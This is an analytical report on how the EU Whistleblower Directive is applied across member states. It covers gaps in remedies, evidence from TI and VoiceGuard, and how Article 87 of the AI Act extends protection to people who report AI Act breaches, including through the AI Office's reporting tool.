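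According to Nowers's summary of the findings, penalties range from €15 to €1 million depending on the state. Authorities and courts rarely impose them, and when they do, they usually choose amounts near the bottom of the range. Reinstatement is rare, and compensation is often slow or hard to obtain. Many laws repeat the Directive's wording on the burden of proof without ensuring that it shifts to the employer. Responsibility is often split among several authorities, many of which lack the power to prevent retaliation. Transparency International's *Whistleblowing Authorities in Europe* adds that no country has institutions that perform all the necessary functions, from advice to enforcement and data collection.

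Rebegea and Terracol also found that authorities and organisations were processing few formally recognised whistleblowing reports. Nowers suggests that people may not know about the law, recipients may interpret it narrowly, or advice may be hard to get. Fear could also explain the low number. Nowers and Terracol also describe real increases in reporting in some member states. These could mean that people trust the channels more, or only that more organisations have a channel and count the reports it receives.

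Better records would help settle this, but Transparency International's *All European countries failing to effectively protect whistleblowers* criticises governments for not collecting and publishing data on cases and their outcomes. Without such data, nobody can tell what share of whistleblowers suffer retaliation, or whether it has fallen since 2021. Nineteen experts cannot supply that figure. They can identify the provisions that cause trouble and describe cases they know, but many of them work for groups that advise whistleblowers and campaign for stronger laws. People whose employers handled their reports properly have little reason to contact such groups.

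Jan Benýšek, head of the insolvency division at the Czech Ministry of Justice, reported his superior's alleged interference in insolvency exams. The government then abolished his post in a reorganisation. According to Transparency International, Czech courts ruled that the protection against retaliation did not apply to structural changes. An employer may therefore avoid having to justify a dismissal by describing it as a reorganisation. Benýšek later won his old job back in an open selection, which Transparency International credits more to public pressure than to the law.

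The whistleblower fared better in a 2023 Irish case. A massage therapist from outside the EU lost her job after refusing to provide sexual services to clients and her boss, and reported her employers. An adjudication officer awarded her €91,000, or five years' pay. The two cases show how much can depend on the court or official hearing the claim, but not which outcome is more typical.

The *Needs Analysis* from the EU-funded VoiceGuard project draws on interviews with 16 whistleblowers and the views of 32 professionals, including lawyers, judges and psychologists. The researchers gathered most of their material in October and November 2025. The whistleblowers came from Luxembourg (five), the Czech Republic (four), Bulgaria, Greece and Spain (two each) and Romania (one). Most had received no acknowledgement of their report or no further news of it. Half had tried more than one channel, often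 because the first had failed. One whistleblower said that colleagues "ran away so as not to damage their position".

Lawyers in the project's focus groups argued that retaliation happens faster than courts can act, so a whistleblower's career is often over by the time they win. They also described retaliation that is hard to prove, such as leaving someone out of meetings or spreading rumours. These accounts help explain why the gaps in interim relief matter so much.

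VoiceGuard's findings cannot show how common such treatment is. VoiceGuard recruited whistleblowers through its partners' networks, civil-society groups and legal clinics. It acknowledges that the sample is not representative and that people with bad or unresolved experiences were more likely to take part.

VoiceGuard's most hopeful finding, which concerns Luxembourg, has the least support. According to Nowers, 80% of respondents there felt that their report was handled professionally and 60% felt protected from retaliation, compared with 12.5% in the other five countries. Only five people responded in Luxembourg, so those percentages represent four people and three people. The 12.5% is one person in eight, so some of the 11 whistleblowers elsewhere presumably did not answer. VoiceGuard also failed to convene a focus group in Luxembourg. It still concluded that failure elsewhere comes from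 "local cultural resistance" rather than a flaw in the law, which is far too much to infer from five people.

The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body that includes employers and trade unions, reached a similar overall view after visiting five countries. Its *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* describes transposition as generally an important step forward but finds major gaps in practice. Many of the people the committee consulted considered the scope too narrow, particularly on social and workplace issues. The committee's agreement makes Transparency International's findings somewhat more credible, because employers have no obvious interest in exaggerating the law's weaknesses.

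### Whether to reopen the Directive

The Commission began its formal evaluation of the Directive in August 2025 with a call for evidence, and ran a public questionnaire from 28 January to 22 April 2026. The call drew 74 submissions, more than half of them from individual whistleblowers. Many described bad experiences, mostly in Ireland, according to Nowers and Terracol.

In April 2026 Transparency International argued that the evaluation should not lead to a revision of the directive. It said the main weaknesses lie in national laws and their implementation, and that reopening the text could undermine existing protection. Nowers and Terracol want the Commission to issue guidance on remedies, penalties and the burden of proof, bring infringement proceedings over defective laws, and publish annual data from each member state. They also want funding for groups that advise whistleblowers.

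Nowers and Terracol's main fear is political. They expect businesses to ask the EU, which is trying to reduce the administrative burden on companies, to raise the threshold for internal channels from 50 workers to 250. This would release firms with 50 to 249 workers from the duty to have a channel. They name no business group that has made this request, so their article is evidence of what campaigners expect rather than of what employers want. The change would also be hard to reconcile with BusinessEurope's position during the negotiations that employees should report internally first.

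NEIWA (2026), a network of national integrity and whistleblowing authorities in Europe, made a submission on the Directive's "review and potential amendment" that included a table of specific problems its members had encountered. These authorities handle reports themselves, so their evidence could be more useful than general opinions about whether to revise the law.

Some evidence supports Transparency International's view that pressure on governments can work without new EU legislation. Nowers reports that Bulgaria, Greece, Ireland, Latvia and Romania have already amended their laws, and that several amendments followed feedback from the Commission or conditions on EU recovery funds. The EU Whistleblowing Monitor reports that Slovakia's government abandoned plans to abolish the national whistleblowing authority after EU enforcement and a court suspension.

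But enforcement can only make states do what the Directive requires. Nowers and Terracol list weaknesses in its text, including the limited material scope, the lack of mandatory reinstatement and the failure to protect organisations that support whistleblowers. Guidance might settle the meaning of "duly justified grounds", especially as the Commission already takes the stricter view, but it could not oblige an unwilling government to protect an advice charity or someone who reports a breach of purely national law. Their statement that the evidence "does not support revision" therefore goes too far. Their case is stronger as a judgement that revision in the current political climate could lose more than it gained.

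The Commission said in 2024 that it would publish its evaluation report no later than 2026, and in April 2026 Nowers still expected it by the end of the year.

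## Reporting breaches of the AI Act under the Directive

An EU law passed after the Directive can extend it to a new subject without revising it. Transparency International advised against a revision in April 2026. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, extends the Directive in one sentence. Under Article 87, the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of people who report them. The only reason given in recital 172 is that these whistleblowers should have protection under EU law. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* reproduces both the article and the recital.

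Article 87 of the AI Act creates no special remedies for AI workers. They rely on the same national law as other whistleblowers in their country, so any weakness in its remedies or its rule on the burden of proof affects them.

### Which breaches count, and since when

Article 87 has applied since 2 August 2026. A month earlier, the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that simplified some of the Act's rules and delayed others. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that 2 August 2026 is still the general start date and that none of the exceptions in Article 113 affects Article 87.

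Those exceptions do affect what a whistleblower can report, because a company cannot breach a duty that does not yet apply to it.

| AI Act rules | Apply from | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices, such as harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Prohibitions added by the Omnibus apply from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Providers have until 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by the start date |
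| Transparency about chatbots, deepfakes and AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Providers of existing generative systems had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and exam marking | 2 December 2027 | Existing systems are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys and lifts | 2 August 2028 | Same exemption |

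The rules on high-risk uses were due to start on the same day as the whistleblower protection, but the amendment delayed them by 16 months. If an analyst at a recruitment agency discovers in December 2026 that nobody has checked the accuracy of the agency's CV-sorting software, the analyst cannot yet report this as a breach of those rules. The rules may never apply to the software if it was on the market before December 2027, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

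The analyst might still be protected if the report also concerns another area of law that the Directive covers. If the software mishandles applicants' personal data, for example, the report could concern a breach of data protection law, which the Directive has covered from the start. The Directive also protects people who report breaches that are very likely to happen, so someone who learns in November 2027 that a company is about to launch a non-compliant system might not have to wait for the launch before reporting it.

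Before August 2026, AI workers could rely only on the Directive's protection for reports in other areas. As Pingen explained in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026), some could already claim protection for reports about product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security. The Commission's position was that the Directive did not automatically protect reports of AI Act breaches.

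The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, disagreed. It argued in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that the AI Act was itself a product safety law, so the Directive already covered it. That reading is hard to reconcile with Article 87, which would have been largely unnecessary if the Directive already applied. The AI Act also contains no provision adding it to the Directive's Annex. The disagreement could still matter to someone who reported a breach before August 2026 and faced retaliation.

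### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, opened a whistleblowing tool on 24 November 2025. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the tool is for people with a professional connection to those providers, or to providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. They can report anonymously in any official EU language and attach documents. A secure inbox lets them follow the report's progress and answer questions without giving their name.

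The AI Office mainly supervises AI systems from the company that also developed the underlying model, and those within very large online platforms or search engines. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* says people can use the tool to report deployers, the organisations that use such systems, as well as providers. National authorities supervise most other systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor is responsible for those that EU institutions use, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

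According to Pingen, the AI Office confirms receipt of a report within seven working days, tells the whistleblower within 14 working days whether it is competent to handle the case, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. These deadlines are close to those the Directive sets for national authorities.

AIWI describes the AI Office's confidentiality standards as voluntary, because the Directive sets requirements for national authorities rather than EU bodies. Three designated staff members receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI advised on the reporting tool's policies, so its praise is not independent, and it acknowledged that it could not verify the protections in practice.

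Of the three complaint channels, only the whistleblower tool allows anonymous reports. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, which is for the general public, requires complainants to identify themselves and excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties of general-purpose model providers. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes another channel, for companies that build products on someone else's model. This channel accepts complaints about those articles, but the company must give its name, and the provider it accuses can gain access to the file.

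### An incident that nobody reported

Suppose an engineer in Munich works for a company that develops a general-purpose AI model. A hospital uses a scheduling assistant built on the model. The assistant malfunctions, and the resulting delay in treatment causes a patient serious harm. The engineer finds messages showing that managers knew about the incident and decided not to tell the AI Office.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, but only if their model poses "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm. Under the Act, serious incidents include serious harm to a person's health, whether the AI system caused it directly or indirectly. If the model was on the European market before 2 August 2025, the provider has until August 2027 to comply, so failing to report an incident may not yet be a breach.

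The engineer does not need to settle all of this before reporting, because the Directive asks only for reasonable grounds.

The engineer may not trust the company's internal channel if senior managers decided to stay silent. In Germany, the Federal Office of Justice runs an external reporting office that can forward information to the responsible authority. The Federal Network Agency also takes complaints about AI Act breaches from anyone, but the engineer might later have to argue that such a complaint counted as a whistleblower report.

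The AI Office is probably the best place to report breaches of the rules on general-purpose models, because Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce them. Santeri Koivula, then an EU fellow at the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit concerned with AI risk), and Karl Koch, the founder of AIWI, wrote in a mid-2025 guide that they expected reports to national authorities to bring the strongest protection. The AI Office did not yet have its own reporting tool. Under Article 6(4) of the Directive, people who report to an EU body qualify for protection under the same conditions as those who report to a national authority. A German court would still have to apply that protection through German law.

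Two months later, the company dismisses the engineer. The reversed burden of proof should help the engineer in court, and the tool's confirmation of receipt would be evidence of the report. Anonymity makes retaliation less likely, but it also helps the company argue that it did not know who had reported. A court might not believe the company if only a few people had seen the messages.

The engineer could claim compensation, but might not get the job back through the whistleblower law. Koivula and Koch list reinstatement and full back pay among the remedies, but Terracol's review found that Germany's whistleblower law offered only money. An engineer in Germany would have to look to general employment law for reinstatement. The AI Office can fine the company but does not pay whistleblowers a reward. If the AI Office takes no appropriate action by the feedback deadline, the engineer can go public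 and keep the Directive's protection.

### A danger that breaks no rule

A colleague of the engineer has a different worry. In tests, the company's newest model gave useful help with making a dangerous pathogen. The company evaluated the risk, added safeguards and documented its work. The colleague thinks that the safeguards are too weak and that the company should not release the model.

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate such risks, which according to the European Commission include biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control. It does not prohibit a model just because it has a dangerous capability. If the company had skipped the evaluation or ignored its results, the colleague could report a breach. A disagreement about how much risk is acceptable would be much harder to report under Article 87. The colleague would need reasonable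 grounds to believe that the safeguards fell short of the legal duty, and a general fear about what the model might do would probably not be enough.

A further difficulty is that Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market. Koivula and Koch considered it unclear whether the Directive would protect reports about risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. This is a serious gap, because people outside the company have little chance of discovering such risks. The AI Act also excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

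The AI Office accepts reports about a wider range of concerns than the Directive covers. The Commission's invitation, as AIWI quotes it, extends to "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". Someone who reports one of these wider concerns could receive a reply but still have no claim under the Directive if they were dismissed for reporting it. Unless national law has a wider scope, their main protection would be staying anonymous.

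### Workers whom the protection may miss

The AI Act covers companies anywhere in the world that place general-purpose models on the EU market, but the Directive does not protect all of their staff. According to AIWI, an employee in California can use the AI Office's tool but has no EU protection against retaliation. The employee might qualify for protection through the US Securities and Exchange Commission if the information shows that the company misled its shareholders, but this requires a separate procedure.

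It is less certain whether the Directive covers people with cross-border contracts. Koivula and Koch state that it covers people who work in the EU under a foreign contract and people who work abroad under an EU contract. AIWI mentions only people whose contracts are under EU law. A researcher in Paris with a Californian contract would be protected according to Koivula and Koch, but not clearly according to AIWI. Koch founded AIWI, so the two accounts may differ only in wording, but the researcher would be wise to get legal advice before reporting.

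AI companies with fewer than 50 workers do not normally need an internal reporting channel. Employees of a 30-person start-up, for example, can still report to an authority and have the same protection against retaliation as employees of larger companies. But they lack a formal way to raise the problem inside the company, where a small team could perhaps have solved it quickly.

A greater risk comes from national laws that protect reports only on a fixed list of subjects. Koivula and Koch noted in mid-2025 that member states had not yet included the AI Act in their whistleblower laws. Germany has since added breaches of the AI Act to the list in its whistleblower law through Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), published in the federal law gazette on 28 July. The change took effect the next day, four days before Article 87 began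 to apply. It came nearly a year after the 2 August 2025 deadline for national implementing laws given in the government's bill, Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026).

By contrast, Oireachtas' *Bill Digest Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), a briefing for the Irish parliament, lists four laws that Ireland's AI bill would amend, and the country's whistleblower law, the Protected Disclosures Act, is not one of them. The omission may do little harm, because the Act already protects reports about breaches of most legal obligations. But workers also need to know where to report, and in mid-2025 Koivula and Koch found that Ireland had not yet designated an authority to receive reports about AI.

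The danger is greater in the states that Terracol found to protect only what the Directive requires, such as Greece and Portugal. The Directive's Annex does not list the AI Act, so a national law that simply copies the Annex will leave it out. A whistleblower could argue that Article 87 fills the gap, since it is part of a regulation and applies directly in every state. The employer could reply that Article 87 only refers to the Directive, which places duties on governments rather than on private companies. National courts must interpret their own law in line with EU law as far as its wording allows, but a closed list gives them less room to do this. Adding the AI Act to the list, as Germany did, is therefore safer.

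It is too early to judge the protection by its results. The European Commission's page on the tool does not give the number of reports. Article 87 has applied for only four months, which has left little time for a whistleblower to report a breach, suffer retaliation and obtain a judgment.

Koivula and Koch list support organisations in several countries for workers who need advice in the meantime, including TI Ireland, which runs a free helpline and legal advice centre. Neither they nor AIWI nor Pingen mention TI EU, so these accounts give no basis for crediting TI EU with Article 87.
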